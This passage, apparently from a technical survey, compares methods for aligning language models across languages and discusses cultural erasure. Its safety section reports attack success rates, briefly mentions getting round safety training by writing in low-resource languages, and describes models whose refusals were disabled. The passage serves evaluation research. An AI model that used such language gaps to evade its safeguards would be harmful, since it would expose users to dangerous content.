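Each factor is the probability of the next English token, given the Chinese answer and the English tokens so far. The product is tiny for a whole paragraph, so the average logarithm per token is easier to compare. This doesn't change the ranking, because the English text is the same for every candidate. An average closer to zero means a better match.

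In one problem from the paper, 182 students suggested mashed potatoes and 166 more than that suggested bacon. The correct English answer is 348, the sum of the two numbers. Before training, the model subtracted them in Chinese and got 16. Suppose the model now gives three Chinese answers. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Chinese answer | Result | Score if the English answer is 348 | Score if the English answer is 16 |
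|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds in the same steps as the English answer | 348 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| B: adds after a longer explanation | 348 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| C: subtracts | 16 | −2.6 | −1.1 |

With $n$ candidates there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three candidates give three pairs. If the English answer is 348, DPO trains on the preferences A over B, A over C and B over C. The two pairs that include C teach the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but A over B teaches it to prefer the more English-like of two correct answers.

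If the English answer is 16, the pairs are C over A, C over B and A over B. The first two train the model away from correct Chinese answers. MAPO doesn't prevent this because it never checks the English answer against an answer key.

She and colleagues also tested PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses the score itself as the reward and increases

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[s(Y) - \gamma \log \frac{p(Y \mid x)}{p_0(Y \mid x)}\right]$$

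The constant γ sets the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point. Unlike DPO, which uses only the order of the answers, PPO also uses the differences between their scores.

The team trained models built for multilingual mathematics, using problems in nine languages besides English: Bengali, Thai, Swahili, Japanese, Chinese, Russian, German, Spanish and French. The table gives average accuracy over all ten languages before and after three rounds of DPO.

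| Model | MSVAMP | MGSM | MNumGLUESub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathOctopus 7B | 41.2% → 57.4% | 39.5% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 50.4% |
| MetaMathOctopus 7B | 53.0% → 64.7% | 45.5% → 51.6% | 39.2% → 52.9% |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | 59.0% → 74.6% | 58.0% → 67.3% | 56.8% → 70.0% |

The gains were largest on MSVAMP, a test whose problems were not used in training. MathOctopus's accuracy on it rose from 27.7% to 48.8% in Bengali, and from 46.4% to 58.4% in English, although the preference pairs contained no English. On MGSM, however, its English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. PPO helped less than DPO, raising the MSVAMP average to 49.3%, but the team only had enough computing power to update part of the model with PPO.

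The choice of translation model made little difference, but the variety of the answers was important. When the team used problems the model had already trained on, the model wrote nearly the same solution each time, and its accuracy on MSVAMP was only 31.6%, compared with 54.9% after one round with new problems.

She and her colleagues also measured consistency, the share of problems a model solved in another language that it also solved in English. This share rose for every language. It is a slightly odd measure of success, because a problem that the model can solve only in Thai lowers the result.

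### Preferring the English answer by default

MAPO still chooses among answers that the model wrote in the other language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, went further and made the translated English answer the winner every time. Their model answers each prompt in English and in another language, then translates both answers itself. This produces two kinds of preference pairs:

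- For the Spanish prompt, the English answer in Spanish translation is chosen and the model's own Spanish answer is rejected.
- For the English prompt, the original English answer is chosen and a translation of another language's answer is rejected.

No person or reward model scores the answers. The preference pairs are useful only as long as the model remains better in English than in the other languages. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. It then produces new pairs for a second round.

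The team trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 14.7% to 20.9% after one round and 22.2% after two. Its win rate in English rose from 24.9% to 34.1%, and its accuracy on school mathematics in the five languages rose from 51.5% to 63.2%. When the team trained the model only to imitate translated English answers, the average win rate reached 18.3% and the English win rate fell to 21.9%, so the rejected answers seem to matter.

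Before training, the team checked whether the English answer was better. GPT-4 scored answers from 0 to 10 and separately compared the two answers in each of 100 pairs per language.

| Language | Model's own answer | Translated English answer | Pairs in which GPT-4 preferred the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
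| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer in 57 of the 100 Spanish pairs. A fair coin tossed 100 times would land heads at least 57 times about 10% of the time, so the check barely supports the default for Spanish or Italian.

Llama 3 scored very low in Japanese and Russian because it often answered in the wrong language, not because it reasoned badly. Training on translated English answers corrects this, since the chosen answer in every pair is in the right language. Part of the gain in Russian, from 7.8% to 19.3%, therefore probably came from learning to answer in Russian. A developer could teach a model to do that without using English as the standard for what a good answer contains.

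The default also conflicts with the data from Dang and colleagues, in which the translated English answer nearly always lost. Both results can be correct, because Dang and colleagues compared the translations with answers from a model trained specifically for many languages, whereas Yang and colleagues compared theirs with the weaker answers of Llama 3. As models improve in other languages, the assumption behind the default becomes less reliable. A developer who copied this method for a 2026 model without repeating the check might train it to prefer the worse answer.

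### Filtering the English references

MAPO may use a wrong English answer as its reference, and the default rule may translate a wrong one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these errors in *CM-Align* by choosing the English answer more carefully. The model answers each prompt 30 times in every language, and the English answer that agrees best with the other English answers becomes the reference. In each other language, the answer most consistent with this reference becomes the chosen answer, and the least consistent becomes the rejected one.

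The method measures consistency differently depending on the task. In mathematics, it compares final numbers, so the English reference is the winner of a vote among 30 English answers. For code, it combines two measures of similarity between programs. For general requests, it turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists.

The team trained three models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. They also retrained the same models with the two earlier methods. The table gives averages over ten languages for mathematics and seven for the other tasks. The figures for general requests are win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

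| Task and model | Untrained | MAPO | English by default | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 58.8% | 60.2% | 57.3% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 57.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 60.2% | 54.5% | 61.2% |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 29.4% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 47.4% |
| Code, Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5% | 48.1% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Code, Llama 3 8B | 38.9% | 49.1% | 42.4% | 53.3% |
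| General, Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.5% | 20.5% | 42.8% |
| General, Qwen2.5 3B | 26.2% | 32.9% | 21.4% | 40.4% |
| General, Llama 3 8B | 44.1% | 51.2% | 42.7% | 55.3% |

CM-Align came first in all nine comparisons. In seven of them, training that preferred English by default made the model worse, including in mathematics with Llama 3 8B, for which Yang and colleagues had reported clear gains. The two teams used different training questions, and the CM-Align experiments left out the repeated rounds that the earlier methods use. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even so, losses this large suggest that preferring English by default is a fragile rule.

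The experiment also measured how mistakes in the English reference affect other languages. With Llama 3.2 3B, a randomly chosen English answer was right for 81.0% of the training problems, and the model trained on these references averaged 62.0%. The English answer chosen by majority vote was right for 90.8%, and training on these answers raised the average to 65.1%. Using an answer key to select only correct references raised it to 65.8%. Wrong English answers therefore harm other languages, but after the vote removed about half of them, the rest lowered the average by less than one point.

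Zhang and colleagues also report that 7% to 17% of MAPO's mathematics pairs had a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, against 79% to 92% of CM-Align's. This comparison makes MAPO look worse than it is, because pairs with two correct answers don't count towards these percentages, and MAPO keeps such pairs, whereas CM-Align discards pairs whose final numbers match. MAPO's uncounted pairs therefore didn't necessarily teach the model something false.

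How the method measures consistency matters as much as the reference. When the team compared mathematical answers by their embeddings, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 57.8%, lower than before training. Two solutions can mention the same students and the same bacon but reach different numbers. For general requests, the method relies entirely on embeddings, and the filter finds the most typical English answer. For the Japanese letter, 30 English drafts would presumably all open with thanks.

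### Scoring other languages with English preferences

A model that has already learned from English comparisons can judge answers in other languages without any English answer to compare them with. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, the same group that proposed the default rule, based this method on the same gain in probability that DPO uses in its loss. After training, answers of the kind that annotators preferred will usually have gained, so the gain works as a score. For an answer $y$ in Spanish, it is

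$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{p_0(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|$$

Here $p$ is the model after English preference training and $p_0$ is the model before it. The prompt $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the Spanish prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. The last term penalizes longer answers, because preference training tends to reward them. The model writes ten answers per prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.

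Keeping the prompt in English was important. GPT-4o compared the two answers in 100 pairs per language, and the team counted how often it agreed with the ranking. The table shows the average across Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| How the answer receives its score | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English prompt, answer in its own language | 65% |
| Prompt and answer both in the other language | 56% |
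| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Reward model trained on votes by users of a public chatbot site | 62% |

Scoring the answers after translating them into English did no better than chance, and training with those scores made the model worse in every language except English. The English-derived scores did about as well as a reward model trained on real users' votes. But GPT-4o may share the preferences of English annotators, so the 65% doesn't show that Spanish or Russian speakers would agree.

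After two rounds of training on 3,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Its answers also became about a third longer, and after correcting for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. The same paper reports a lower uncorrected win rate, 17.0%, for this model under the default rule.

In a separate run on languages with less training text, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. English preferences can only select the best of the ten answers, which doesn't help much if all ten are poor.

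This method transfers a standard of quality from English without making the model copy English answers. The standard here comes from a dataset of English comparisons judged by AI models. A Japanese letter could keep its seasonal opening and still be preferred, provided the opening doesn't lower its score. Yang and colleagues describe their subject as general alignment and leave adaptation to individual cultures for later work.

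*MPO* (2025) applies a related idea to safety. The reward gap measures how much more highly a model rates a safe answer than an unsafe one. This gap is usually wider in English, so the method uses the English gap to guide safety training in other languages. This avoids relying equally on preference data from every language, which varies widely in quality. The paper reports a larger reward gap than DPO achieves in every language tested. This shows that the training worked as designed, but the gap doesn't measure how often the model still complies with dangerous requests, which a developer would need to check separately in each language.

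### What supports an English reference

The strongest reason to use English is accuracy. In the CM-Align tests, the untrained Llama 3 8B solved 75.6% of the mathematics problems in English, 63.6% in Spanish and 39.2% in Swahili. Whether a developer should replace another language's answer with the English one depends on how often each answer is right when the other is wrong.

If success in one language were independent of success in another, the English answer would be right and the Swahili answer wrong on 46% of the problems, with the reverse on about 10%. Copying the English answer would then correct nearly five mistakes for each one it introduced. For Spanish, the shares would be 28% and 16%, so copying would correct fewer than two mistakes for each one it introduced. The real ratios are probably better for English, because a problem that is hard in one language tends to be hard in all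 of them. But the benefit shrinks as accuracy in the other language approaches accuracy in English.

Another reason to use English as the standard is that most languages have few or no human comparisons, and collecting them takes time and money. A developer with a good English dataset can improve a model in several languages with a few thousand translated prompts. If developers refused to use English until every language had its own data, Bengali speakers would have a worse model in the meantime.

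Some safety requirements also shouldn't depend on language. If a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent, it should refuse in Swahili too. Dang and colleagues cite research in which people got around a model's safety training by writing in languages with little training data. A vote across languages could make this worse if the model's refusals were reliable only in English.

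### Where English has no special authority

Researchers know that English answers are more accurate in mathematics because anyone can check the results. No similar check shows that English answers are more accurate about manners, law or values, including how to thank someone in Japanese or whether to tip in Tokyo. A model may write better English than Japanese and still describe only American customs.

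The problem is clearest in law. Thai law punishes insults to the king with prison, while US law protects mockery of the president. A model trained to repeat its English answer in Thai could tell users that satire is safe when it could get them arrested. Laws also differ between English-speaking countries. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 21 in the US and 18 in England, so the model's English answer depends on which country dominates the training text.

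Safety rules divide in the same way. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous everywhere, but Multi3Hate showed that annotators in different countries often disagree about hate speech. A developer who uses the English reward gap as the guide for hate speech also adopts English-speaking annotators' judgments about what counts as hateful. "Safety" is therefore too broad a category for a single decision about whether to use English as the standard.

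The published results provide little information about these cases. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and many of the other test questions are translations from English. The general requests in the CM-Align tests are an exception, since their creators adapted them to each language and had people check them. CM-Align improved results on those requests, but a win against GPT-3.5 Turbo may reflect better grammar as easily as better local knowledge, and the published averages don't separate the two.

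Training other languages to match English also hides any mistake it spreads, because the languages then agree and comparing them no longer reveals the mistake. Training on a majority vote has the same problem.

A developer can test the assumption before training by collecting prompts on which the English answer and the local one disagree. For mathematics, an answer key can show which answer is right. For customs or law, people who live in the place have to decide, using guidelines written in their own language. Results are best reported separately by topic, since a high score in arithmetic could hide a low one in etiquette. The sample also has to be large enough to rule out luck as a likely explanation. The English answer being right in 57 of 100 disagreements could easily be luck, but 228 of 400, the same share, would happen by chance less than once in 300 tries.

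## Testing what each rule costs smaller languages

Comparing answers before training can show whether English is a suitable reference, but a developer also has to test the trained model to see what training on that reference did. A rule can raise the average score across languages while speakers of one language get worse answers about their own country.

### Three scores for every language

A useful test is to train a separate copy of one model with each rule, using the same prompts, and compare every copy with the original.

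| What to test | Questions | What to record in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | Questions with the same correct answer everywhere, such as chemistry | Accuracy and consistency |
| Local knowledge | Questions about customs, laws and daily life, with an answer key from people in each place | Accuracy, and how often the model gives another country's answer |
| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Harmful requests answered, harmless ones refused, and replies in the wrong language |

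Each local question is worth asking twice, once with the country named and once without. The version that names the country tests whether the model can still answer correctly about the custom. The version that doesn't tests whether the model still uses the language to infer where the user lives.

Averages across languages can hide large changes. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, a vote across 16 languages left one model's average accuracy on commonsense questions unchanged, but accuracy rose by 13 points in Portuguese and fell by 4.5 points in English and 5 in Swahili. With 200 test questions per language, the Swahili drop is ten questions and could be due to chance, but a developer who saw only the average wouldn't know to check.

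Consistency scores can mislead even more. Qi and colleagues use RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. If $T_j$ is the set of the top $j$ answers in one language, $T'_j$ the same set in the other, and $M$ the number of candidates, then

$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \, \frac{|T_j \cap T'_j|}{j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

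The weights are largest at the top of the ranking. With four candidates, first place has 64% of the total weight. If the English ranking is A, B, C, D and the Swahili ranking is B, A, C, D, the score is only 0.36. If the Swahili ranking is instead A, D, C, B, the score is 0.85.

Two random rankings would score 0.38 on average with four candidates and 0.16 with ten. A model can therefore look more consistent on a four-option exam than on factual prompts with ten candidates just because the exam has fewer options.

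RankC also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. When the team trained Qwen2.5 7B to follow English on commonsense questions, the model's consistency between English and Swahili rose from 35.8 to 42.6 out of 100, but its accuracy in Swahili fell from 27.0% to 19.5%, about the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

INCLINE, a method that shifts a model's internal representations towards English while it answers, produced a more extreme case. It raised another model's consistency on exam questions by 26.5 points but cut its accuracy by 27.2 points, to the level of guessing. The model had started choosing the same letter for nearly every question. Consistency scores are therefore of little use without accuracy scores.

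### English reference, vote or shared ranking

In their September 2026 comparison, Qi and colleagues trained and tested three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B) on factual prompts in 17 languages, exam questions in 14 and commonsense questions in 16. The exam and commonsense questions are multiple-choice, so the model answers with a letter.

One version of each model learned from an English reference. The team names MAPO as its example of this approach, but the rule it describes is closer to preferring the translated English answer by default. A second learned from a vote across all the languages, as in CALM.

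The third version used direct consistency optimization (DCO), which aligns the rankings of candidate answers across languages without using an answer key or a vote to pick the correct one. Suppose a model asked where Charles II of Spain was born ranks Madrid above Vienna in English and Vienna above Madrid in Korean. Using English as the reference would train the model's Korean answers towards Madrid. DCO trains the two rankings to match, and either ranking can change.

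Each cell in the table gives the change in consistency, then the change in accuracy, in points, after training on all the languages together.

| Model and test | English reference | Vote | DCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, facts | +21.0 / +18.1 | +2.3 / +2.1 | +15.6 / +15.0 |
| Qwen, exams | +1.2 / −0.3 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +8.9 / +2.5 |
| Qwen, commonsense | −1.4 / −13.4 | +0.6 / 0.0 | +10.1 / +5.2 |
| Gemma, facts | +2.1 / +1.8 | +0.2 / +0.3 | +20.4 / +19.6 |
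| Gemma, exams | +5.3 / −2.4 | +1.1 / −0.3 | +11.6 / +0.8 |
| Gemma, commonsense | +0.9 / −1.5 | +0.5 / −0.4 | +15.8 / +5.8 |
| Aya, facts | +11.6 / +9.8 | +0.4 / +0.3 | +12.9 / +12.6 |
| Aya, exams | +0.2 / −0.6 | +2.2 / −0.6 | +9.0 / +0.9 |
| Aya, commonsense | −0.1 / −1.1 | +0.1 / −0.2 | +7.5 / +2.6 |

DCO improved both measures in every row. Three of the five people who ran the comparison also helped develop DCO, so an independent replication would be valuable. It is also unclear why accuracy rises, since DCO gives the model no information about which answer is right. Models may be more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes, which would give the correct answers more influence when DCO reconciles two rankings.

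The vote had little effect, probably because many of its targets were wrong. Only 38.6% to 59.5% of the winning answers were correct, depending on the model and dataset. CALM's own vote covered only three languages, whereas this one included many in which the models are weak. On factual prompts, 46.5% of Qwen's voted targets were correct, compared with 62.2% of its English answers to the test questions, though the two figures come from different questions and aren't strictly comparable.

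The English reference worked well on facts but lowered accuracy in all six multiple-choice rows. When the team trained on English and one other language at a time, Qwen's accuracy fell by 11.3 points on exams and 12.6 on commonsense questions. Bad references can't easily explain these drops, since Qwen answered 84% of the commonsense test questions correctly in English. Qi and colleagues suspect the format. Unlike "Madrid", a chosen answer of "B" carries almost no meaning that the model can connect with the question.

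Even DCO did little for the weakest languages on exams. Before training, the three models answered 30% to 32% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. DCO raised these scores by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Aya's consistency in Yoruba rose by 9.9 points, so its Yoruba answers came to resemble its English ones without becoming much more accurate.

The gains were also mostly limited to questions like those used in training. Models trained on factual prompts improved very little on exams, so a developer who trains on trivia shouldn't expect consistent answers about tax or medicine. DCO training on commonsense questions did raise consistency on exams by 4.0 to 7.2 points, presumably because both use option letters.

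### Did local knowledge survive?

Qi and colleagues then tested whether training on shared facts had damaged the model's local knowledge. They used GeoMLAMA, a set of 125 questions about customs, rules and geography in different places. One question is when people normally shower, and the expected answer for China is the evening. The team left country names out of the prompts, so the model had to infer the place from the language.

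Accuracy stayed fairly stable. With the English reference, the change ranged from −0.9 to +2.0 points across the models and training sets. DCO's results were mixed, and the largest drop the paper highlights is 2.6 points, for Gemma.

The team also looked only at questions whose correct answers differ between English and another language, using Qwen after training on facts.

| Accuracy on questions with differing answers | Before training | English reference | DCO |
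|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (100 questions) | 56.0% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Persian (60 questions) | 15.8% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

This is reassuring, but a sample of 60 is small and could easily hide a real loss of several points. The Persian gain of 4.2 points comes from two or three questions. Qwen's accuracy on Iran was also so low to begin with that it had little room to fall. Consistency rose for both languages, by up to 4.8 points, but greater agreement is not an improvement when the correct answers differ.

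The tests of local knowledge don't cover majority voting, because the team trained on English and one other language at a time, and a vote between two languages can't break a disagreement. C-3PO's losses suggest that voting may be riskier, at least when the training questions are themselves cultural.

The damage was slightly greater on open-ended questions. The team asked models trained with DCO about everyday life, using questions from BLEnD without the country names, and counted an answer as correct if it matched one that local people had given. In seven of nine settings, average accuracy outside English changed by less than one point. The worst result was a loss of 4.28 points, for Gemma after training on commonsense questions. That average covers only Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, the non-English languages that the two datasets share.

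To explain why local knowledge mostly survived, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two groups, to separate GeoMLAMA questions whose answers depend on culture from those with one answer everywhere. It could do so from either the words of each question or the model's internal representation of it. If a model already represents the two kinds differently, training on one kind may barely affect the other.

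Qi and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected names or translation style instead of culture. The result also calls for caution because each internal representation consists of thousands of numbers, and with only 125 questions, a straight boundary can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. The finding would be much stronger if the probe could sort new questions from another dataset.

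### A study that found cultural erasure

A year earlier, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They warned that training for uniformity can cause cultural erasure, in which a model loses the ability to give locally appropriate answers. In their example, a model might answer "What is the emergency number?" with 911 in every language.

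They place each method on a plane with two axes, both of which measure changes from the untrained model:

$$\text{transfer} = A_{\text{shared}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{shared}}^{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{localization} = A_{\text{local}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{local}}^{\text{before}}$$

$A$ stands for accuracy. An ideal method would have positive transfer and positive localization. A method that improves shared knowledge but causes cultural erasure has positive transfer and negative localization.

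The team tested Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used exam questions to measure shared knowledge and a multiple-choice version of BLEnD without country names to measure local knowledge. All four methods they tried improved shared knowledge on average but reduced local knowledge.

Cross-lingual optimization (CLO) reduced accuracy on local knowledge the most, by an average of 3.4 points, while raising accuracy on shared knowledge by 1.9 points. CLO adapts the DPO loss to prefer a Korean answer over an English one when the question is in Korean, and the reverse when the question is in English. A method that makes the model's internal representations of translated sentences more similar raised shared-knowledge accuracy the most, by 2.3 points. Ordinary training on translated conversations raised it by 0.9 points and reduced local-knowledge accuracy the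 least.

Whether CLO's trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users ask. If a share $s$ of their questions concerns local matters, the expected change in accuracy is $1.9(1-s) - 3.4s$, which is negative when $s$ exceeds about 36%. This calculation weights every question equally. A user who mostly asks about local benefits or school rules would lose accuracy even if the average user gained.

About 40% of the BLEnD questions include an option associated with the US or the UK. Han and colleagues found that as training progressed, the model chose that option more often when the question wasn't in English. This happened with all three training methods, so at least part of the drop in correct local answers came from a shift towards American and British ones. The team recovered some of the missing knowledge by adjusting activity in particular layers, which shows that this knowledge was still in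 the model.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies share no training method, and they differ in several other respects that could affect local knowledge.

| | Qi and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Three models, two of them labelled as instruction-tuned | One pretrained model |
| Training material | Short questions about facts, exams and common sense | About 6,000 English conversations, translated into six languages |
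| Methods tested on local questions | English reference, DCO, INCLINE | Translated conversations, CLO, aligned representations, steering towards English |
| Local test | GeoMLAMA; open-ended BLEnD | Multiple-choice BLEnD |

The training material is probably the most important difference. A question about the birthplace of a Spanish king contains nothing about daily life in Korea. Conversations written in English can contain advice about food, work or family that assumes a Western reader, and training a model on Korean translations of them teaches it to give that advice to Koreans. CLO's chosen answers are in the user's language, but their content still comes from English conversations.

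The starting model may also matter. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained on many conversations, some perhaps translated. If that training erased local knowledge, the newer study's baseline would already include the loss. Han and colleagues started from a pretrained model, so they could observe the damage as it happened.

The format of the local test could also change the result. The multiple-choice questions offer answers from other countries, so even a slight shift towards American habits can change the model's choice. In an open-ended test, a model can give a vague answer that matches no country's answer key, both before and after training.

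These two studies don't show which difference was decisive. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on each kind of material with the same method, then testing both copies on both BLEnD formats. Until then, the stable GeoMLAMA results are a reason to prefer culture-independent training questions, but they don't show that aligning translated conversations is safe.

### How far English safety training reaches

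For safety rules that should hold in every language, the question is whether English training reaches smaller languages at all.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this in 12 European languages. The study started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled, then used DPO on harmful requests, always with a refusal as the chosen answer. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. The study counts Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as lower-resource languages.

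| Training data | 8B model: six larger languages | 8B model: six smaller languages | 70B model: six larger languages | 70B model: six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All but English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the 70B model, though, attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this and declared the model safe.

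The English set had 2,889 examples and the full set had 34,668, so some of the improvement may come from having twelve times as much data rather than from the added languages. Runs that trained the 8B model on one language at a time are more informative. In those runs, English examples protected Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Polish speakers better than examples in their own languages did. Transfer in the other direction was weak. After training only on Latvian, the attack success rate in English was still 35%.

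English-only training had a different drawback in the smaller model, where it cut the share of replies in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Someone who asks in Slovak about self-harm and gets an English refusal may not understand it. Attack success rates don't measure this, and a model that refuses everything would score well on them. Automatic classifiers labelled the replies, so their weaknesses in Latvian or Slovenian could also affect the figures.

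Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for English training in *One Anchor for All*, which studies models that read both text and images. They looked for neurons that respond to harmful text and harmful pictures, both in English and in at least one other language. They then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English safety examples. Across six languages, the average attack success rate on requests with harmful text fell from 26.8% to 5.7% in Gemma, from 14.7% to 2.8% in Llama and from 18.4% to 5.9% in Qwen.

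The French rate in Llama rose from 2.0% to 3.9%, so not every language gained. The six languages were Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, all with abundant training text. Shi and colleagues used prompts in all six to choose the neurons, so the method depends on multilingual data even though the safety examples are in English. A developer with no harmful prompts in Hausa couldn't look for neurons shared between English and Hausa.

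Evidence from African languages is less encouraging. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and rewrite the prompts to fit local ways of speaking. The researchers then examined the models' internal activity instead of their replies.

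For each language, they averaged this activity over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the model separates the two. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English vector and $r_\ell$ the vector for another language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

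The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A value of 100% means that the harmful prompts move the model as far in the English direction as English ones do. The value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations the team tabulated, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Local rewriting made little difference in most cases, so unfamiliar idioms don't seem to be the main obstacle.

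A low value doesn't prove that a model will comply with a harmful request. The model might detect harm in Hausa through a separate pattern and still refuse. Only a test of its replies could show this. The models are also fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the result undermines the assumption that English safety training creates one general way of detecting harm that works in any language.

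These findings can all be true because English training appears to carry over well to languages with plenty of text, less evenly to smaller European ones, and perhaps hardly at all to languages such as Twi. Developers can therefore reasonably start with English safety data, but it is a poor substitute for testing in each language.

### One safety directive in 16 languages

Developers also steer models with written instructions, without further training. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested one such instruction, which told an agent to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. In the simulations, ten AI agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure imposed increasingly coercive rules, including forced intimacy.

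In the first 150 simulations, Fukui varied how many agents had the directive. As that number rose from zero to ten, an index of group dysfunction fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. In later simulations across 16 languages, the directive had the intended effect in eight and either had no effect or made the index worse in the other eight.

The index measures safety only indirectly. It counts keywords, adding points for private thoughts and sexual content and subtracting points for protective speech, so an agent who names a sexual act to object to it could raise the score. The Japanese groups did better when measured by refusals. When all ten agents had the directive, 74% of the Japanese agents refused the forced intimacy, compared with 37% of the English ones.

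The methods section raises further doubts. One passage says the directive stayed in English in every condition, but another lists it among the materials translated into each language. The paper also says Fukui standardized the scores within each condition, which would make every condition's average zero, yet the reported averages differ widely.

The simulations all use one scripted scenario, and the Japanese reversal did not hold across the three model families tested. The results give developers a reason to test English instructions in other languages, but they don't show that such instructions endanger Japanese users.

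### Minority languages and dialects

Most of these experiments test national languages and cultural facts, not contested values. There is an answer key for when people shower but not for whether a joke is hateful. So neither the stable results on GeoMLAMA nor the losses on BLEnD show what a resolution rule does to a minority's moral views.

Catalan, a minority language in Spain, is one of the few minority languages in the comparison by Qi and colleagues. DCO raised Qwen's accuracy on shared facts by 18.1 points in Catalan, compared with an average of 15.0 across all the languages. Catalan's similarity to Spanish and French may have helped. Neither test of local knowledge includes Catalan, so DCO's effect on questions about life in Catalonia is unknown.

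Smaller languages tend to be left out of these tests. BLEnD covers Amharic, Assamese, Azerbaijani, Hausa and Sundanese, but the team couldn't include them because they aren't in any of the three training sets. GeoMLAMA has Hindi and Swahili, but the factual training set lacks both, and the most detailed analysis of differing answers covers only Chinese and Persian. Each rule's drawbacks are therefore best documented for the languages with the most data.

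Effects on dialects are even harder to detect. BLEnD associates some languages with several regions, and Han and colleagues chose Spain for Spanish and South Korea for Korean. A model could therefore lose all ability to answer questions about Mexican customs without any change in its Spanish score. Arabic has the same problem, since a single score may combine places as different as Morocco and Iraq.

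None of these experiments asked speakers of a minority language or dialect to judge the trained models' replies. To test a model for Moroccan users, a developer would need prompts that Moroccans wrote in their everyday Arabic and Moroccan readers to judge the answers. A test translated into standard Arabic could miss both the wording the model handles poorly and the answers that would seem foreign to Moroccans.

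## Collecting and keeping separate judgments

A developer who wants to know how Moroccan readers judged an answer needs data that records their judgments separately. Nobody can recover individual judgments from a majority-vote label, but if the dataset keeps them separate, later users can combine them by any rule.

Keeping separate judgments is of little use if only one person judges each item. The PRISM dataset records the judgments of each of its 1,500 participants, but only one participant judged each conversation. If an American and a British participant scored conversations about immigration differently, they may have disagreed, or they may have asked different questions and received different answers. Researchers can use PRISM to find groups that tend to give different scores, but not to find two people who disagree on the same item.

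### A procedure that leaves the choice of rule open

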